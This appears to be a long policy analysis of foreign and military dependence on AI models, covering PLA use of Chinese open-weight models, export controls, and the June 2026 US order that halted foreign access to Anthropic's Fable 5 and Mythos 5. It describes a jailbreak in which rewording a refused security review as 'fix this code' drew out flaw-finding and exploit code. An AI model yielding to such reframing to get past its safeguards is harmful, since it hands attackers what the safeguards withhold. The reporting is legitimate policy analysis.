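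In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that cites newer notices. Both committees' Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, but the report's examples resemble CSET's. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the examples include servers for a command system that would run both Qwen and DeepSeek, and a medical project in which either model would help write patients' records. In May 2026 a project to develop software and AI agents called for four families of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax), all running on an internal network with no internet connection.

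This range of models may be new. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The numbers are too small to prove a trend, but a buyer that pays nothing for the weights has little reason to commit to one developer.

A request for proposals shows only what a unit wanted. The unit may never have found a supplier, or may have shelved the system after a trial. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick write that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Reuters could not verify all the tenders collected by another research group, the Jamestown Foundation, according to The Jerusalem Post. The records probably also miss a good deal, because the most secret purchases are unlikely to appear in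 public and a unit whose engineers download a free model does not have to buy anything.

### Adapting models on closed networks

Engineers use a published model for secret work by copying its weights onto a network with no outside connection. They can then let the model search a military unit's documents, or train it further on them. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* reports that a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on a more ambitious version in December 2024. The institute proposed training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals, satellite imagery and reports from human sources, so that the model could help at every stage of intelligence work. The application does not prove that anyone built the system.

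Some military researchers also use American models to train Chinese ones. In this technique, called distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of them from Jamestown's research, and found distillation in wide use at military institutions. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks.

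GPT-3.5 was old by the time their paper appeared, so the case shows that the method works, not that they had access to the newest models. A distilled model also gains only part of its teacher model's ability. Several of the other papers describe narrow systems, such as an image-processing model shrunk to fit on a drone.

### What "the PLA uses DeepSeek" can mean

News reports often say that the PLA "uses DeepSeek", a phrase that can describe quite different situations. If a unit runs the model that DeepSeek published, American or Taiwanese forces can download the same weights and measure what the model does well and badly.

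Once a unit has trained its copy of a publicly released model on its own intelligence reports, outsiders can no longer inspect the adapted model. It may be much better at that unit's work, but its general ability still comes largely from the public release.

A frontier model that a Chinese company kept private and supplied only to the state would be more serious, because nobody abroad could test it or even be sure it existed. There is no public evidence that the PLA has one. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's most capable models come from commercial companies rather than the government. The closest thing to a hint is in the House report, which says that people associated with a PLA cyber-espionage bureau visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel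 between the bureau and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed.

### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

Chinese developers at first relied on foreign open-weight models. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's models, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Within a year Alibaba and DeepSeek had open models among the world's best.

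A company that is behind the leaders and little known abroad can win users by giving away its model's weights. Foreign customers can check the model for themselves and run it without sending their data to China. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the result as a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Releasing the weights also saves the company chips, since customers who download a model run it on their own hardware.

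The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese AI companies bear their losses.

The committees treat all this as one deliberate strategy, which probably overstates how much Beijing planned. The companies had good commercial reasons to publish their models, and a free download ties users only loosely to the developer. Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese model developer. Stronger ties would have to come later, when users want the next version. Some new licences already require large commercial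 users to negotiate separate agreements.

### How chips limit the army and its suppliers

Running a published model takes few chips by industry standards. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which need an American licence for sale to China, to do research with a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-weight Qwen. At one byte per weight, two of the sixteen chips could hold both models. McFaul and Bresnick count this among hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests are hard to reconcile with the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. But many requests also require Chinese technology, and outsiders do not know how many American chips the PLA has obtained.

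The shortage matters more to the companies that train the models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations. Partly because of the shortage, Chinese companies favour mixture-of-experts designs, which have a very large number of weights but use only a small fraction of them for each word.

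In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from getting around its controls by renting chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about two years to repeat one of China's largest training runs, but they could hold about twenty copies of Kimi K3. Controls of this kind therefore do little to stop the PLA from using existing models. They can slow the arrival of new ones, as McFaul and Bresnick argue, because the PLA gets its best models from the same companies that sell to civilians.

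### How Beijing could close the tap

A Chinese developer that objected to military use of its models would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse in public and sue. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The state also invests in AI companies, finances much of their infrastructure and can undo their deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the two sides had to reverse the sale after a security review led by China's economic planning agency.

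Beijing has an incentive to use this power differently as its companies catch up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing gives technology companies more freedom when it feels behind and tightens control when it feels strong. The article appeared in July 2025, when China's confidence in its AI was rising but its economy was weak, and Singer and Sheehan expected this combination to make policy harder to predict.

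On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In recent years Beijing has used this catalogue mostly for fields it dominates, such as processing rare earths. The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of any model that meets one of three tests: training with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a global top-ten ranking for certain capabilities. No released Chinese model met the first test in October, but one more year of growth at the frontier's recent pace, fivefold a year, would bring the largest to that threshold. Four met the second, including Kimi K3, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key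 tech* (2026).

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would ban some exports outright, including AI that generates and disguises malicious code capable of attacking defence or core government systems.

The draft has generous exemptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, according to its answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Exporters already have to register before they send any of the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to a state-media account quoted in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the outflow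 continue while making clear that it can stop it.

The draft also allows Chinese companies to let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, a form of access the supplier can later cut off. If officials granted the automatic licences more slowly, companies would have a reason to stop publishing models and sell access instead.

Some Chinese companies have begun to restrict what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights in November 2026. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models before release. Pressure from Beijing or a wish for revenue could equally explain Alibaba's decision. In March 2025, Yoon predicted in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* that companies might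 restrict access to their free models once foreign rivals began to profit from them.

### What a foreign army depends on when it runs a Chinese model

If a defence ministry in Asia or Europe downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on an isolated network, Moonshot, the model's developer, cannot read the ministry's questions or switch the model off. The ministry still needs chips, which are probably American-designed, and engineers who can keep the system running without Moonshot's help.

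It also depends on choices that Moonshot made in training, which might include hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Adding knowledge that a developer left out is harder than training away a refusal, so the new models with reduced cyber skills may be less useful for testing a country's own networks, even if the ministry can alter them freely.

Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Washington may object to an ally using Chinese models. Beijing and the companies also decide what to publish next. If they stopped publishing, the ministry would be left with the last models it had downloaded, while the PLA could go on getting newer ones at home.

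## How Washington can cut off or ration foreign access

Unlike Beijing, Washington can in effect withdraw its companies' best models from foreign customers, because those customers mostly use them over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. By that night Anthropic had switched both off for all customers, including Americans. The department lifted the order after eighteen days, but American officials still help decide which foreign organisations get the most powerful models, and how long after American organisations they get them.

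### From a bug report to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and passed any that touched on hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

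Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon, which is both one of Anthropic's largest investors and a competitor, promptly told Anthropic. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning.

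The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

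Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because that was the only quick way to be sure of obeying. The order took effect at once and covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and hide their location with a virtual private network. Even perfect location data would not have identified a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as a foreign national.

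Customers in allied countries lost both models without warning and usually without contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski note that organisations' continuity plans had covered supplier failure but not the possibility that a supplier would obey its government. Anthropic's older models kept working, so anyone who could make do with Opus 4.8 carried on the same evening. Those who used Mythos for cyber defence lost the most.

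### Two accounts of the danger

According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, the researchers in Amazon's test took open-source code with known security flaws, added others, and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the new wording produced much of what the safeguards had blocked. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

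The government took this very seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why the order applied only to Anthropic. The fear had some basis, because Fable and Mythos were the same model. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

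Anthropic answered that Amazon's technique fell far short of this. It repeated the test on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

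Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That is awkward for the government because, according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

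Unless officials had evidence they have not released, this jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a public model. They probably acted more out of a general worry about who was getting Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos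 sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed blocked until he lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the public could use it again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and computing power for official tests. No statute required any of this. The settlement looks much like "a de-facto licensing regime", which is how someone familiar with the matter had described the first letter to Axios a day after it.

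### An export without anything leaving the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this by publishing rules and lists of controlled items. Exporters then apply for licences, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the applications.

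In an "is-informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need the other departments' formal approval and that those departments did not review this one.

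Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Applying these grounds to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to reach foreigners inside the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a French citizen in California, the regulations treat this as an export to France.

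It is doubtful whether letting the French citizen put questions to Fable releases its technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Sending the weights to a server in Paris would most easily fall under the law, but ordinary customers never receive them. An answer might also fall under it if it contained the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's order restricted access itself rather than particular kinds of answer, and the government's legal case for restricting access is the weakest of the three.

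BIS had long taken the opposite view. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that use of software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests that the House did not think BIS already had this power.

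Commerce's best reply would probably be that access does leak technology if a Chinese company can distill Fable, copying some of its ability by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with the rules on ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. If the rule excludes object code despite that risk, the possibility of distillation hardly seems a reason to treat every conversation with a model as an export.

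Lawyers disagree about how weak this makes the order. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

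The dispute makes little practical difference to a foreign defence ministry, because a ministry cut off in this way would lose the model long before it learned whether the order was lawful. Anthropic obeyed within five hours, while the appeals court in Washington took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of the company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

An earlier attempt to control models was much more orderly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which placed model weights under export control for the first time. This control applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted open-weight models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the framework also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American technology, countries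 under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power they could import.

France, Germany, Japan and Australia were in the top tier, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an exception that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights anywhere not under an arms embargo.

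This rule controlled model weights, not the use of a model, so it would not have affected a German ministry that used Fable over the internet. It would have affected a ministry that wanted a closed model on its own servers, though Germany would have been among the favoured countries. The June 2026 order, by contrast, put Germans and Chinese in the same category.

Allies in the middle tier complained about the rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The administration did not formally repeal the rule, and with it the listed control on weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The regulation that repealed the rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries.

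This new regulation covers chips, not models, but it is relevant to the legal argument about Fable. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity to a foreigner is not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the regulation as a significant exception to that advice. Officials seem to feel less bound by the distinction between shipping a product and letting someone use it. An ally could look up its tier under the old rule, but now it would have to guess how Washington would treat it the next time a model caused alarm.

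### Who got Mythos

Rationing began before the June order. In April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to twelve American technology and financial companies, then to about forty more American software companies. Under Project Glasswing, the companies were to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers found them. Within weeks, according to ORF Middle East, the White House blocked a proposal to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and the supply of computing power.

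Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, mostly operators of critical infrastructure or suppliers of widely used software. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

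One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that American officials suspected of links to China. The US government asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic quickly did so. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which trained A.X K1, though SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. Washington did not need a formal order, and South Korea's alliance with the United States gave the company no evident protection.

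Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer within days. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU was still seeking access through Glasswing and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU therefore always had an American model for cyber defence, even while it lacked Mythos.

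Britain has a special position because its AI Security Institute tests models for their developers. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June order made no exception for it. The British and American governments were working together again by late July, when the institute and CAISI published a joint comparison of China's Kimi K3 with leading American models whose safeguards had been switched off for the tests. Few states are allowed to test models this way, but that access does not give the British armed forces the right to use them in operations.

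Australia's security agencies were also denied access to Mythos. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the American government should not have withheld it from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At the time, Anthropic still limited Mythos largely to financial institutions, big technology companies and cloud providers, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. A security expert quoted there said Australia wanted to be first in line, but he understood the caution.

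Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in July that trusted partners should help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The November chip regulation then added a licence requirement for advanced American chips going to the UAE, with an exception for preapproved buyers.

### Rationing by request

OpenAI limited access to its next model at the administration's request, without any letter from Lutnick. On 26 June it announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners approved by the government, and to others in the following weeks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI called this a short-term step.

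The arrangement resembles one that Trump had set out in an executive order on 2 June. Under that order, companies may volunteer to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Asked in July what would make the next company volunteer, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal". Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have since let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

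A few weeks' delay can matter a great deal in cyber operations, though it hardly matters when a ministry uses a model to summarise reports. Glasswing's original members found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about two months. Other countries share some of the benefit, since a repaired browser is safer for everyone who installs the update. But outsiders are unlikely to check software that only a foreign defence ministry uses.

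Washington has made plain that it expects allies to help the United States win the AI race, but it has not published specific terms for access to American models. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs to AI. The EU also sent a delegation to negotiate a regular dialogue on models, chips and cyber security, though Regnier insisted that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a scheme for giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. None of this proves that European governments signed anything to get Mythos.

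### Chokepoints and panopticons

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a theory of this kind of power in 2019 and called it weaponised interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because everyone prefers to join the network that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which is the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which is the panopticon effect.

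One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgium-based system through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to the June order, which they see as closing a chokepoint. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise compares American control of AI models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. The basic conditions for a chokepoint are present, since a few companies under American jurisdiction supply something the rest of the world wants and cannot easily make.

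In other ways the case fits badly. SWIFT could disconnect Iran alone, whereas Anthropic could not disconnect foreigners without also disconnecting Americans. The order's immediate target was an American company, with allies as bystanders, and it came with no demand on any foreign government. Foreign users also had alternatives. They could still use Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's current ones, and anyone with enough chips could run a Chinese model that, in Anthropic's tests, reproduced the results that had caused the alarm.

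The rationing of Mythos fits the theory much better. Its developer knows every customer, so the government can have one organisation removed, as it apparently did with the Korean company, with almost no effect on anyone else. Such targeting is hard when models are sold on an open market. Armed forces are exposed to it because they are identifiable customers even when they buy an ordinary commercial product. In March 2025 Washington selectively cut off another service, suspending Ukraine's access to American satellite imagery for several days while pressing it to negotiate with Russia.

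The panopticon effect is also visible, though less developed. Anthropic began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has promised the government reports on significant patterns of misuse. This falls far short of handing over an ally's prompts, but it does leave the data in an American company's hands.

The theory also predicts that users of a hub will look for alternatives once a state has exploited it. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and several middle powers have since started or expanded national programmes. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to shift at least marginally towards Chinese open-weight models, as quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

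These are warnings and forecasts, and the signing of Pax Silica suggests the opposite. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere, which would profit if governments left American AI, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". That seems the most likely outcome, since nobody gains by giving up an American model before losing access to it.

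### The precedent of GPS

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is an earlier case of allied armed forces relying on a service that Washington controls. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, China built BeiDou and the European Union built Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance of access in a crisis is fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI, because private companies with duties to shareholders stand between the ally and the American government.

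The precedent shows that allies will pay a great deal to insure against a cut-off that has never happened, but such insurance may work less well for AI. A navigation satellite does the same job for a decade or more, and a position fix that was good in 2016, when Galileo began its first services, was still good ten years later. A frontier model is out of date within months. Europe could therefore catch up with GPS once and then maintain its system, but a European AI developer would have to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic again every year.

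Modern receivers use GPS and Galileo together, so Europeans did not have to give up the American system to protect themselves from losing it. A defence ministry can likewise use the best American model while it is available and keep a second one ready, though the protection this gives depends largely on how good the second model is.

American export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading. In the 1990s the government treated it as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Controls on access to a closed model avoid this problem as long as the weights stay secret, but they do not limit access to published models of similar ability.

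### When the company decides

A supplier can also cut off a foreign military because it objects to what the military is doing. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report and said that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work for Israel, including cyber security.

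Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft acted. A customer can move stored data to another cloud company in days, so the withdrawal caused only minor disruption. A unit that has built its workflows around one company's model would take longer to recover from losing access, as the Pentagon's six-month replacement of Claude suggests.

A refusal by Elon Musk's company SpaceX had more immediate effects. In 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, to be extended to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and Ukraine had no comparable service to use instead.

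Access to other suppliers protected the Pentagon when one company objected. It also protected users affected by the June order, which named only Anthropic. But switching between American suppliers would not help a country if Washington told all of them to stop serving it. The country could then rely only on a non-American model or a copy already running on its own servers.

### Would lost revenue prevent a repeat?

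Washington may be reluctant to cut off access again, because American developers earn money abroad that they need to train their next models. Rozenshtein observes that the government had reason to fear a long ban would shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that every unpredictable pause pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. The administration also wants other countries to build on American technology, and it restored access in under three weeks.

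But the prospect of lost sales did not stop the first order. Officials issued the letter about a day after hearing about the jailbreak, without a review by other departments, and Anthropic bore the cost. The lasting damage to the company also seems small. Investors valued it at $965 billion shortly before the order and at about twice as much by November. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) credits the government's actions against the company with a surge in public use of Claude. An official looking back on June could reasonably conclude that the industry can survive another short interruption.

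The R Street Institute expects some administration to use the power again, because it now exists and requires no public proof of harm. Another worldwide shutdown of a popular model still looks unlikely, because foreign revenue protects users of those models most. It protects users of restricted models much less. About 200 organisations had Mythos in June, and removing a few of them would barely have affected Anthropic's sales. Delaying a new model's foreign release by a month costs the developer even less.

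A foreign defence ministry probably has even less financial leverage over a large developer than the Pentagon does. It is also easier to identify, because it signs its contract in its own name, whereas in June foreign customers were hard to cut off quietly because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans.

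## What a foreign supplier can see and shape while access continues

A defence ministry that never loses access to its foreign model is still exposed to the supplier. Depending on where the model runs, the supplier may be able to read what staff ask and alter the model after the ministry has tested it. The supplier's rules also affect which tasks the model refuses, and the supplier's training choices affect the model's advice, often in ways nobody intended. NATO's version of Maven avoids only some of this exposure.

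### What a hosted model gives away

When an officer sends a question to a closed model on the developer's computers, the text may be encrypted in transit, but it must be decrypted before the model can process it. In a system such as Maven, the request also includes records the software has looked up, so a question about a brigade's fuel could reveal the brigade's name, stocks and position, and a series of questions could reveal a plan. Even a supplier that never read the requests could count them and notice that a headquarters had begun working through the night.

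The supplier may promise not to look at a customer's data, but it has to obey its own government. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains that the US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that he could not. He added that such a transfer had never happened. But according to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Microsoft can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded, and it has to ask the American authorities for permission to tell the customer.

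Congress wrote the Act for law enforcement, and using it to read an allied army's questions would stretch that purpose. But if the US government did so, the army might not find out. Anthropic keeps Fable requests for 30 days, so it would have recent ones to hand over.

Britain's Ministry of Defence recently signed a £400 million deal with Google Cloud for secure communications with the United States. The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) reports that the ministry told Bloomberg its data was safe in data centres in Britain, but did not address the Cloud Act. Storing the data in Britain gives little protection, because the Act applies to the company wherever it keeps the data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, calls the Act a legal "kill switch". The Act is mainly about disclosure, so that term better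 suits the export controls that Washington used in June.

The surest remedy is to run the model on computers that no foreign company operates. A ministry that cannot do this can restrict a hosted model to material it could reveal without serious harm, but that excludes much of the intelligence and planning work it wanted the model for.

### Whose rules the model follows

A developer can enforce its usage policy through the contract, through filters on its servers, or by training the model to refuse requests that violate it. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic over the terms, but a smaller foreign customer is more likely to have to accept the standard ones.

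Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, compares reliance on a foreign model to India's purchase of Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to integrate its own weapons. A model's buyer is worse off in one respect, because nobody can list in advance everything the model will refuse, whereas Indian engineers know which parts of the aircraft they cannot change.

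Even a written rule is a poor guide to what a model will do. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes how the company asked a Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, for air-defence software. The model's reasoning text quoted an instruction not to assist with "military or warfare activities", but the model wrote the code anyway. The code called on six software components that did not exist, so it caused the customer more trouble than a refusal would have.

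Chinese developers also have to follow their government's rules on political content. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the country involved. Chinese models refused requests about China substantially more often than requests about foreign or fictional countries. They were particularly likely to refuse requests that could help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This would hardly affect a supply officer in Europe, but it could obstruct a Taiwanese or Japanese analyst studying unrest in China.

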